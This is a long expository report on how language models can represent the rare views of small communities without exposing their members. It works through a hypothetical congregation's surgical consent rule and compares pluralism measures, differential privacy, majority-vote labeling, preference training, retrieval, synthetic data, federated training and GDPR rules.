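Suppose people hold five views about surgical consent, including the congregation's. If a model lists four of them and adds one that nobody holds, it scores 4/5 on both measures. Coverage counts every view equally, so omitting a view held by 300 people lowers the score as much as omitting one held by 100 million. This makes listing the form most favorable to small groups, as long as somebody puts their view on the reference list.

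Validity is harder to establish from the forum, because twelve posts by one woman can't show that anybody else holds the rule. A short newspaper article confirming that others do would help more than remembering the hernia post in detail.

Listing several views doesn't require a separate model for each community either. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined the answers of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a single small model trained to give several views. There is little evidence on how well such models serve small groups. Wu and Bodhwani found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, and all four used the general population as their reference. None tested whether a model lists the views that people in a particular country or subgroup support.

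### Speaking from a view

A letter written from the community's standpoint must accurately state the number of elders, that the patient consents aloud, and perhaps what happens if an elder can't come. The model can store these details in its weights, or the member can supply them when she asks for the letter. If she does, the weights don't need to contain anything about her community.

Testing a steerable model also takes data from the group. A model may change its answers when a user names a community without getting any closer to what the community believes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare both sets of answers with answers from real people:

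improvement = distance(unsteered answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers)

Suppose 90 percent of the members say that a surgeon may not go ahead on a signature alone. The unsteered model gives that answer 5 percent of the time, and the model steered to "religious conservative" gives it 20 percent of the time. Steering reduces the distance from 0.85 to 0.70, but the model still gives the wrong answer 80 percent of the time.

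The developer can't calculate this without asking members. If 20 of the 300 answer, the estimate of 90 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Pooling their answers with those of similar groups would reduce that error, and Wu and Bodhwani accept pooling if researchers state their assumptions. But for this congregation, pooling would shift the estimate towards the answers of congregations where a signature is enough.

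### Matching a view's share

A developer can match a view's share using only a count of the people who hold it. Suppose ten people in a survey of 2,000 hold some view. A standard way to release this count with differential privacy is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the result (Drechsler and Bailie, 2024, *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data*). One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 people.

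The survey is already less precise than that. A different random sample of 2,000 would have given a different count, with a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 3.2 people

The squares of independent errors add, so the two errors combine to about 3.5 people. The privacy noise makes the count only about 10 percent less precise. In *Differential Privacy and Survey Sampling*, Bonnéry and Jamme (2025) treat sampling error as a form of privacy noise and calculate how much protection it gives. Drechsler and Bailie warn that the extra privacy from sampling can disappear if an attacker knows that a person took part.

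Most surveys ask many questions, so each respondent affects many counts. Simple composition adds up the privacy losses from these counts, so a developer who spreads ε = 1 evenly over 100 questions has 0.01 for each. The noise on each count then rises to about 141 people, which hides a group of ten.

The privacy blogger Ted, in *The magic of Gaussian noise*, recommends Gaussian noise instead for such cases. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, with a small δ, but the amount of noise grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The table compares the two kinds of noise at a total ε of 1, with δ = 0.00001 for the Gaussian noise.

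| Questions | Laplace noise (standard deviation, people) | Gaussian noise (standard deviation, people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 50 | 71 | 26 |
| 100 | 141 | 37 |

Even noise of 37 people would obscure a group of ten. A larger survey would solve the problem, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of respondents. With 24,000 respondents, about 120 would hold the view, roughly three times the combined error. The developer could also allocate more of the budget to the question that matters, but would have to know in advance which question that was.

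Differential privacy is harder to apply to real surveys. Statisticians weight answers to correct for people who don't respond, and Drechsler and Bailie note that these adjustments can greatly increase one person's effect on the result, which requires more noise. Some methods fill gaps by copying another respondent's record, so that person contributes several records and gets weaker protection than the stated ε. In 2022, the US Census Bureau concluded that "the science does not yet exist" to apply differential privacy to its American Community Survey.

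An ordinary survey would almost certainly miss the congregation, because a random sample of 2,000 people from a country of 300 million would include, on average, 0.002 of its 300 members. The count would have to come from the community, perhaps from a membership list, and noise of 1.4 people would barely change the total.

### From a count to a model's answers

Published percentages can be enough to train a model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model using only the share of Americans who chose each answer to questions in OpinionQA, not any individual's set of answers. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before fine-tuning.

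More than half of that gain required no new knowledge of people's opinions. Making the original model less confident in all its answers, by an amount fitted to the survey data, reduced the distance to 0.17. Training on one topic helped with others only when the topics were related. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* became worse at creative writing.

A small average distance can hide the loss of even a fairly common view. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 70 percent of a group choose one answer, 20 percent a second and 10 percent a third. A model that gives the shares as 70, 30 and 0 percent has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from the group, but it never gives the third answer. Totals can also hide errors about groups. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size favor an option, a model that swaps the two figures still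 gets the overall share right.

A model may also have fairly accurate information about a group's opinions and not use it when answering. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that when a model is asked what percentage of a group would choose each answer, its estimates are closer to real opinion than the probabilities it assigns to the answers when responding as a member of the group. Those probabilities concentrate on one or two options. Storing more about people would not fix this, because the model already has better information than its answers reflect.

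### Majority votes

Minority views often disappear even when a developer does nothing to protect privacy, because many developers collect several people's judgments of a text and keep only the majority's. If three raters are chosen at random and there are two possible labels, a view held by one rater in ten is the majority label on about 2.8 percent of texts, and a view held by one in a hundred on about 0.03 percent.

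Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the effect of training on majority labels in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right about 80 percent of the time on posts where the raters agreed and 58 percent of the time on disputed ones. On the disputed posts, about 29 percent of its predictions matched a rater in the minority.

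Some of that 22-point gap is unavoidable, because only one label per post counts as correct. A model that had learned a dissenting rater's standard would lose points for applying it. Some of the dissent may also be error, since three raters are too few to distinguish a different standard from a misreading. But the raters also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58 percent highlighted largely the same words. This suggests that many of them read the post the same way but had different standards for what counts as hateful.

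Keeping more information about the raters did not help. Training on the proportion of raters who chose each label made no significant difference. Muhumuza and colleagues then gave the model a separate output layer for each of 106 raters and averaged the layers' predictions, and the gap widened to 28 points. They point out that averaging can remove minority judgments that individual layers have learned. If that happened here, the model stored information about individual dissenters but averaging removed it from the final answer, so the dissenters bore the privacy risk without being represented.

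### Averages

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared five ways of handling disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using a different version of the ratings each time.

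| Ratings used in training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Averaging worked nearly as well, perhaps because each response had only about three raters, so one dissenter could shift the average a lot. Among 2,000 raters, ten who chose 1 when everyone else chose 4 would lower the average only to 3.985. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting, but it doesn't show that averaging preserves rare views. It also measured only the models' toxicity, not whether they represented dissenters.

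The choice of raters also affected toxicity. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and using only the majority rating. Agreement within each group was also weak, so a model trained only on ratings from women, or only on ratings from conservatives, still learns from conflicting ratings.

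### How training narrows opinion

After collecting ratings, developers often use preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the responses that people prefer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the formula for where this training ends up if it works perfectly:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

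The reward measures how much raters as a whole like the response, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer 90 percent of the time and a minority's answer 10 percent of the time, and the majority's answer earns one more point of reward. At β = 0.5, training reduces the minority's share to about 1.5 percent. More ratings from the same population would not restore that share, because it falls this far even when the developer knows the reward exactly.

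*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) shows how much variation this kind of training can lose in practice. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a 92-country survey of values. Language models turned each person's answers into a series of invented requests for advice, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that did not. The researchers then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

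Each version moved closer to its country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, and the average error fell by 16 percent (Japan) to 28 percent (India). But the five versions remained much more alike than the five countries. The average distance was 0.494 between two countries and 0.089 between two versions, so preference training kept about 18 percent of the variation. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses, kept 23 percent after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two.

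The training data were not the main problem, because a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the invented responses alone 78 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. When Agarwal and colleagues put a country's nine scores in the original model's prompt, the model often did no better than without them. Even when a count or an average can contain all the information a developer needs, the model may still need many examples before it acts on that information.

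These results concern whole countries, and *PLURAL*'s sample of 100 people per country is too small for rare perspectives.

Models can also narrow the range of opinion within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave language models short descriptions of real survey respondents in twelve countries and asked them to answer as those people. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the spread matches. Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22 before any training to follow instructions and 0.59 after the first stage of that training. The most accurate model, which had also received preference training on survey answers, had a ratio of 0.50 overall, with 0.70 to 0.87 for rich Western countries but only 0.11 for Nigeria. Sampling its answers more randomly, up to the model's unaltered probabilities, barely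 changed the overall spread.

Skobelev and colleagues dispute that such narrowing is inherent in language models. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, the typical match rate for three of their four models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After supervised fine-tuning on enough real answers from three surveys, the typical rate was close to the human rate for all four. They also proved that a model's match rate must approach the true rate as its probabilities approach those of the population.

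The two findings are compatible, because Ziaei's lowest score among models trained to match individual answers came from preference training. Ziaei's one supervised model also lost a little spread, but the test used only its most likely answer to each question, which can hide variation. Supervised training on a population's own answers therefore looks better than preference training for preserving that population's range of opinion. The match rate is still a poor test for rare views. A view held by 0.5 percent of people adds only 0.005², or 0.000025, to the chance that two answers match, so a model could lose the view entirely and still pass.

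### When a faithful answer does harm

A model can harm people by representing some views faithfully. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. *PLURAL* keeps such opinions by design. If a respondent thought men should have more right to a job than women, its method produced advice defending that position.

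Training on *PLURAL* hardly changed the models' average error on equality between the sexes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may have prevented improvement, because matching some countries more closely would require the models to endorse unequal rights. This may not fully explain the result, since the models also got worse at matching countries on kindness and generosity, where the conflict with safety is less obvious.

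The congregation's rule could cause harm too. A chatbot that takes the congregation's view might tell a relative that surgeons must wait for the elders while an unconscious patient is bleeding. It might also press the rule on a member who would rather just sign the form.

One reply is that a model can report what people believe without recommending it. Wu and Bodhwani separate the accuracy of a description from the choice of what to do with it. A chatbot could tell a nurse that many members want two elders present and that the patient's own wishes come first. This works well for listing views, especially if the model gives the support for each one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest doing so to avoid false balance. It works less well for steering, where the user has asked the model to argue from within a particular view. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need to rule out steering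 toward some perspectives, such as hateful ones.

Ali and colleagues argue that including more people can make models safer, since their least toxic models were trained on every rating. This weakens the claim that inclusion and safety always conflict. But all their models had the same goal of reducing toxicity, so the result doesn't show what to do about a view that can't be expressed faithfully without denying someone else's rights.

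The number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to whether a model should express it. The belief that men have more right to jobs is common in some countries, while only 300 people hold the rule about the elders, and it mostly affects them. Requiring a minimum level of support would exclude the less harmful view and admit the more harmful one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that no technical method can make such choices, and that the people affected need ways to contest them. LaCroix would ask whether a model is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", which is a better question than whether it is aligned in general. But a community of 300 would have little power over the answer unless the process for contesting these choices gave it a specific right to be heard.

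Taking part can also hurt members of a small group. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that targeted communities help judge hateful posts about them, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats does psychological harm. They call for participation to be voluntary and fairly paid, with mental health support.

A developer who decides that a model should not express a view must also decide whether the model should retain it, because filtering the model's answers does not change its weights. If the model had memorized the hernia post, filtering would leave the woman who wrote it at risk of exposure without giving her community any representation.

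## Which methods can carry a rare view without exposing a person?

Filtering a model's answers comes too late for the woman who wrote the hernia post, because the model has already learned from it. To protect her, a developer has to change what reaches the model. Several methods try to do this, and they differ in what the model receives, whom an outsider could still identify from it, and how much of the view is lost.

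Any member of the congregation can separate the rule from the story around it, but a model with only the post to learn from cannot. Methods that let members make this separation require far less private information about anyone.

### More posts, or one account for the public

Posts by other members would let the model drop the details that differ between them, but each post would also give it another family's story. The developer would be asking perhaps ten people to publish accounts of their operations so that the model could store less about one person. The model would learn the rule well, along with some of the disagreement about it, but neighbors could recognize all ten people.

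The congregation could instead publish an account of the rule that doesn't mention any real operation. It would explain that a patient consents aloud before two elders, and what happens if an elder can't come. A model might still have to memorize this account, since nothing else in its training data contains the rule. That would do little harm, because anyone who extracted the text would get a page meant for the public. The developer could also leave the account outside any differential privacy (DP) guarantee and repeat it in training until the model learned it. The same treatment wouldn't be justified for ordinary forum posts, because their writers had other readers in mind.

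An account can still point to its author. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) lists community-specific references among the signals that can narrow down who wrote a text. It also found that clues from writing style and personal life were especially common in a sample of Twitter conversations. If the woman drafted the account in the style of her twelve posts, a reader could connect it to them. Editing by several members would make that harder, but it would not stop the hospital manager from reading the account and moving members down the surgical list.

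The main loss is disagreement. If the elders approve the text, it may leave out the members who are content to sign a form, and a model that learned only from it would present the rule as unanimous. The congregation could avoid this by stating in the text how many members follow the rule and where they differ.

### Text supplied when someone asks

With retrieval, the developer can keep the account in a separate document store instead of the model's weights. When a nurse asks about the congregation, a search finds the account and adds it to the prompt, and the model uses it to answer. A member can also paste the account into her own conversation. If the congregation withdraws the account, the developer deletes one file and later searches no longer find it. Old conversations may still contain copies, and if the developer trains on them, the text can end up in the weights.

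*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists retrieval as one remedy for the loss of rare knowledge, which can happen when a model generates answers as well as in training. Many chatbots discard the least likely words before choosing the next one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 95 percent chance and "no" a 5 percent chance, and a setting keeps only the most likely words that together reach 95 percent. The model will then never answer "no", even though its weights hold a trace of the rare knowledge behind that answer. Retrieval can add an account of that knowledge to the prompt, which can make "no" the most likely answer.

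Relevant facts in a prompt don't guarantee a correct answer. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patients' signs. Those models needed medical knowledge that the prompt did not contain, whereas the account would contain the answer about signatures. A question about vaccination would be closer to the medical case, because the model would have to work out what the rule implies.

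Retrieval protects people only if the stored text is fit to publish. Storing the hernia post itself would be more dangerous than training on it, because the model would see the exact words, including the hospital and the month, whenever the search found the post. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) adds two risks that exist even when the weights contain nothing private. An assistant that explains a recommendation may reveal something from the user's history, such as her religion, to a nurse looking at the same screen. Details that are harmless separately, such as the account, the user's town and the date of her operation, can also be revealing together.

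### A short profile in place of a record

Retrieval can supply a description of one person as well as of a community. Replacing a person's past answers with a value profile of the kind Sorensen and colleagues tested greatly reduces what the model receives. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), which used a dataset with over 100 answers per person, written profiles were about 20 times shorter than the answers they summarized.

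Summarizing the record can also prevent copying. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) had a language model simulate film viewers. When the model was given their raw viewing histories, it tended to repeat titles from them. When it was given short summaries of their tastes instead, the entropy of the films it named, a measure of variety, rose from 6.4 to 9.3, compared with 10.1 for real people. Unlike a summary of film tastes, which can be useful without naming any titles, a summary of the member's values has to mention the elders.

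Profiles of people who hold rare views generally have this problem. Singling out one person in a country of 300 million takes about 28 bits of information. If only the congregation's 300 members want two elders present, mentioning this in a profile supplies 20 of those bits. Removing that sentence protects her better, but the profile then no longer helps with the question about the signature. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that shared profiles could ease privacy concerns, but a shared profile would also omit the wish for two elders.

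Sorensen and colleagues warn that a profile inferred from someone's answers may expose values she did not want to reveal. They think it may be better for people to create their own profiles, perhaps through an interview, or at least to correct the inferred ones. Their tests suggest that such corrections would have predictable effects. When another language model was given two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A member could therefore write one sentence about the elders, keep it on her own phone and send it only with questions about medical care.

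Profiles are weaker where a view depends on fine distinctions. In the study of privacy decisions, one question was whether a smart thermostat could share its history with an entertainment app, and the profiles predicted only 41 of 58 answers correctly. If the member wants elders present for surgery but not for an injection, she would have to write that down.

### Synthetic data

A developer can also train on artificial records that imitate real ones. For the hernia post, a language model could write a hundred stories about invented patients who consent before two elders. But with only one post to work from, the model, like any other learner, might keep the brother and drop one of the elders. A member who checked the stories could catch both mistakes, but by then she would have done most of the work of writing an account herself.

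Synthetic data makes more sense for large tables of records, where the question is whether it represents small groups as accurately as large ones. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 490,000 American census survey records, with roughly ten white people for every Black person. It compared one model of the whole population with separate models of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The table shows the results for AIM, the best overall of the methods tested. "Misfit" is the average distance between real and synthetic data across pairs of attributes, multiplied by 100. "AUC loss" is how many points lower a model scored at predicting people's income level when trained on synthetic records instead of real ones.

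| Measure | Privacy | Modeling | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | No DP | Together | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| Misfit | No DP | Separately | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| Misfit | ε = 1 | Together | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| Misfit | ε = 1 | Separately | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 |
| AUC loss | No DP | Together | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
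| AUC loss | No DP | Separately | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| AUC loss | ε = 1 | Together | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AUC loss | ε = 1 | Separately | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |

Without DP, separate modeling cut the misfit for Black people by about three-quarters and removed most of the gap between groups. At ε = 1, it barely improved the fit, and income predictions for Black men and women were worse than with a single model. A separate model has to learn everything about its group from that group's records, including patterns that all four groups share. When the group is small, the privacy noise is large compared with the signal in its records.

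The benefit without DP was also less general than the misfit figures suggest. With a simpler method called MST, separate modeling without DP doubled the AUC loss for Black men, from about 8 to 16 points. Neither of the two Black groups was tiny, since each had about 18,000 training records by a rough calculation from the paper's figures.

### Federated training

In federated training, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data, using its own computers, and returns the changed parameters to a server, which combines them. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used this method to learn the preferences of different groups without collecting their answers in one place.

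In PluralLLM, each group holds survey questions along with the share of its members who chose each answer. An existing language model turns every question and answer into a list of numbers. The group then trains a small network that looks at some of its questions and shares, and predicts the shares for the rest. It sends the network's parameters to the server, which averages them across groups:

new parameters = sum over groups of (group's data / all data) × group's parameters

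The server returns the average to every group for another round. The researchers trained on 60 percent of the groups in international surveys by the Pew Research Center and tested on the others. Alignment with the unseen groups was about 4 percent better than when one computer trained on all the data, and differences between groups were about the same.

Srewa and colleagues also report that PluralLLM learned 46 percent faster, but this compares 634 federated rounds with 1,180 passes through the pooled data. Each round included six local passes, so federated training took about 3,800 passes. The method may need fewer exchanges with the server, but the result does not show that it needs less computing.

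The formula gives small groups little influence because it weights each group by how much data it has. If the congregation supplied 50 of the 50,000 survey answers across all groups, its parameters would get 0.1 percent of the weight in the average. The later systems changed this weighting. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (December 2025), the same researchers used the finished predictors to train a chatbot. The server sends the chatbot's answers to every group, and each group scores them with its own predictor and returns only the scores. The server then combines the scores into one reward. A plain average counts every group equally, whatever its size, but can still leave one group poorly served. Using only the lowest score helps that group but ignores the others.

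*APPA* (2026) develops a compromise from the earlier paper. The server keeps a running average h of each group's past scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and sets

group's weight ∝ exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

A group that has averaged 0.6 therefore gets about seven times the weight of one that has averaged 0.8. When the groups' scores are almost equal, the server uses a plain average instead. Across three small language models, this method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent over plain averaging. It usually gave a better overall score than using only the lowest group's score, although on one set of American surveys the smallest model did better with the lowest score alone.

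These results need some caution because the researchers scored the chatbot against PluralLLM's predictions of each group's views, not against the original survey answers. If PluralLLM wrongly predicted that the congregation accepts a signature, the chatbot would earn a high score for agreeing. The groups were also countries or broad categories such as Protestants and men. A congregation that joined as its own client would have as much say as a country, but nobody has tested a client that small.

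### Local data is not private data

Keeping raw data local does not provide differential privacy, because the parameters or scores a group shares depend on its data, and nothing in the federated method limits how much they reveal. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge in *PluralLLM* that an attacker could infer sensitive information from shared parameters.

Scores can also reveal a lot about a group. For a yes-or-no question, one of the later systems' measures equals 1 minus the gap between the chatbot's share of "no" answers and the group's. If the chatbot's share is zero and the group returns a score of 0.1, the server can calculate that the group's predictor gives "no" a 90 percent share. This is ordinary polling data for a country, but in a group of twelve, a share close to eleven-twelfths suggests that one person dissents, and the others may be able to guess who.

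To get a DP guarantee, the clients or the server would have to limit each contribution and add noise. Whether the model can still learn the view then depends on the privacy unit. If the unit is a client and the congregation is one client, the noise must hide whether the congregation took part, so it hides the rule as well. If the unit is a person, the noise only has to hide each member, and the model is more likely to learn a view that many of them share.

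Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, argue that noise may especially harm preference training. In a common form of this training, each update is the difference between two gradients, one for the preferred response in a pair and one for the other. That difference can be small compared with the noise, especially early in training. They conjecture that the number of pairs each client needs grows with 1/ε², so moving from ε = 2 to ε = 0.5 would require sixteen times as many. They have not proved this, and their experiment, with 120 pairs and a 16-million-parameter model, is too small to settle it.

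Jiang and colleagues also point out a danger unrelated to noise. Servers defend against sabotage by discarding updates that look very different from the rest, but an honest group with an unusual view can look just like an attacker. They give the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an intruder who spreads medical misinformation. One remedy they suggest is to treat clients as hostile if their preferences are too far from a shared starting point, which could exclude the congregation because of the rule it joined to contribute. Another is to check each client's answers to questions known to be safe. The congregation would probably pass that check, since its members answer most questions much as other people do. Jiang and colleagues accept that neither remedy can reliably distinguish honest groups from attackers.

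### Contributions that can be withdrawn

Once a server has averaged a group's parameters with everyone else's, it can't simply subtract them if the group withdraws. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that keeps contributions separate. The model is a mixture of experts, with several parallel modules and a router that chooses which of them process each word. All data owners start from the same public model. Each owner trains a new module on its own data alongside an unchanged copy of the public module, so that the new module learns to work with it. The owner then gives the developer the module without the data, and the developer adds it to the model. The owner can withdraw by having the developer remove the module.

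In a test with modules for mathematics, code and educational text, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points across a range of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the contributions removable therefore lowered the average by 3.7 points relative to the stronger pooled model, but did not lower it when computing was equal. In a larger version, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks.

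A module can leak its training text while it is part of the model. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original. They extracted 0.7 percent of the documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6 percent from a separate model trained on the mathematics. A model that had never seen the documents reproduced 0.1 percent, because some continuations are easy to guess. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy.

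Withdrawal is also imprecise. The highest score came from a version whose router had extra training on public texts chosen to resemble each owner's data. That training adjusted the routing for all the modules together, so a faint trace of a withdrawn contribution might remain. Without the extra training, the score was 46.7. Owners can also only remove whole modules, so one member who wanted to leave would have to persuade the congregation to train a new module without her.

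The biggest obstacle for a small community is the amount of text. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens. If the congregation's 300 members had to supply that much, each would need to write about 125 million words, which would take over 300 years at a thousand words a day. Training repeatedly on less text would reduce the amount they had to write but increase the risk of memorization. Shi and colleagues mention other research on much smaller add-ons, which would suit a congregation better and which owners can also withdraw.

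### A looser privacy budget for small groups

A looser privacy budget for smaller groups, as Feldman suggests, would let a private model learn more from each member. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives the example of ε = 2 for a minority and 0.5 for the majority. At ε = 0.5, the group bound alone would allow a model to answer the question about the signature correctly 90 percent of the time once six members had contributed. The sharper ceiling, which also limits how fast wrong answers can become rarer, would require eight. At ε = 2, two members would be enough under either limit.

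The same change weakens the members' protection. Ignoring δ, a trained model can raise an attacker's odds that a given person contributed by a factor of at most 1.6 at ε = 0.5 and at most 7.4 at ε = 2. The people easiest to identify would get the weaker guarantee. The developer would also need a list of the congregation's members, which is itself sensitive. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* acknowledges that separate budgets raise the question of who deserves more protection. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) examines whether budgets are fair given the burden DP already places on each group.

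Separate budgets also have a technical weakness, which Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*. A common way to provide separate budgets is to vary how often training draws on each person's data. In the example above, a member's post would appear in batches roughly four times as often as a majority post. The average batch size stays fixed, so when many people choose strict budgets, training has to draw more often on everyone else. The noise is also adjusted to keep each person's ε and δ as promised. But ε and δ describe only one point on a curve of possible risks, and two training procedures can have the same ε and δ but give attackers quite different chances of success. Other people's choices can therefore change a person's risk even when that person's ε and δ stay the same.

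A member's actual risk therefore depends on the privacy budgets other people choose. Kaiser and colleagues showed that people who coordinate their budgets can make a chosen victim easier to detect without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. Their attacks succeeded against 62 percent of the people they targeted. They propose adding a third number to the guarantee to cap this extra risk. Developers can also help small groups without promising them less privacy. For example, *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming and Sanyal, 2026) found that adjusting sampling and clipping for each group can raise accuracy for the worst-served group under DP.

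### Communities of 12, 300 and 30,000

Suppose three communities, with 12, 300 and 30,000 members, have the rule about the elders. No study has compared these methods at these sizes, so the verdicts in the table are reasoned judgments.

| Method | 12 people | 300 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal posts from more members | No | No | Yes, with DP for each person |
| Account written for publication | Only if all twelve agree | Yes | Yes, preferably several |
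| Text supplied at the time of use | Yes, by a member | Yes | Yes |
| Self-written value profile | Yes, if the member keeps it | Yes, if the member keeps it | Yes |
| Synthetic data | No | Only if members check it | Yes, but not from a separate model at ε = 1 |
| Federated training | No | Doubtful | Yes, with DP for each person |
| Removable module | No | Only as a small add-on | Yes, if it has a large archive |
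| Looser privacy budget | No | No | Seldom necessary |

In a community of twelve, almost any published detail identifies somebody. Knowing that a member was born in March leaves, on average, fewer than one other candidate. DP can't solve this, because a model trained with it can't learn anything from so small a group. By the rough calculation for VaultGemma, about fifty texts would have to push the model in the same direction just to equal the noise. The best choice is for a member to give the rule to a chatbot herself when she needs help, using a service that neither keeps her conversations nor trains on them. The chatbot can then write her letter to the hospital accurately, but it will never mention the view to anyone else, so a nurse who asks which groups have special rules on consent won't hear of this one.

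For the congregation of 300, a published account in a searchable store is the strongest option. The nurse gets an answer without learning anything about the brother, and the congregation can correct or withdraw the text. The developer could also include the account in ordinary training so that the model can list the view without a search, but the congregation should know that training is hard to undo. A private vote could test whether the account is accurate. If all 300 took part, DP noise at ε = 1 would change the reported share by only about half a percentage point. Federated training looks doubtful at this size because the congregation's update could be lost in the noise or mistaken for an attack.

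In a community of 30,000, learning from members' own writing becomes defensible. If one member in a hundred wrote about the rule, the model would have 300 independent sources. If the developer limited each person's influence as strictly as VaultGemma limits each sequence's, the 300 writers' combined influence could be about six times the typical noise, provided their posts all moved the model in the same direction. Knowing that someone is a member also reveals less, since adding their birthday still leaves about 80 candidates. A published account would still be useful for stating the exact rule, while members' posts would show how they disagree about it. But a community this large may contain a branch of twelve people who require three elders. Training that protects each person would probably teach the model the rule about two elders but not the branch's rule, so the developer would need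 to use the methods that suit a community of twelve for that branch.

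## What do data protection law and community data rights ask of model builders?

An account written for the public is safer than the hernia post, both legally and in practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. A page explaining the congregation's rule describes a practice, so little or none of it falls under the GDPR. The hernia post describes the woman and her brother, whose neighbors could recognize him even if she didn't name him. Even though anyone can read the post online, a company that collects it is processing personal data about both of them and needs a legal ground to do so.

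### Beliefs as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or health, unless a listed exception applies. The hernia post falls into two of these categories, because it reveals her religion and his operation. Many rare perspectives are beliefs of this kind, so a developer who learns them from the people who hold them will usually handle specially protected data.

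One exception is for data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board cites a 2023 ruling against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the person had intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information public. The woman's posts might pass that test for her own religion, but not for her brother's hernia, because he published nothing.

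Under the same ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Any large web crawl contains such an item. But regulators have not treated all web-scale training as unlawful on this ground, and Ireland's regulator did not stop Meta from starting to train on Europeans' public posts in May 2025.

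The congregation itself has more freedom, because another exception lets a religious body process its members' data for its own activities, as long as it doesn't disclose the data outside without their consent. It can therefore keep a membership list and count how many members follow the rule, but it needs the members' consent before giving the list to a developer who wants to set a separate privacy budget for them.

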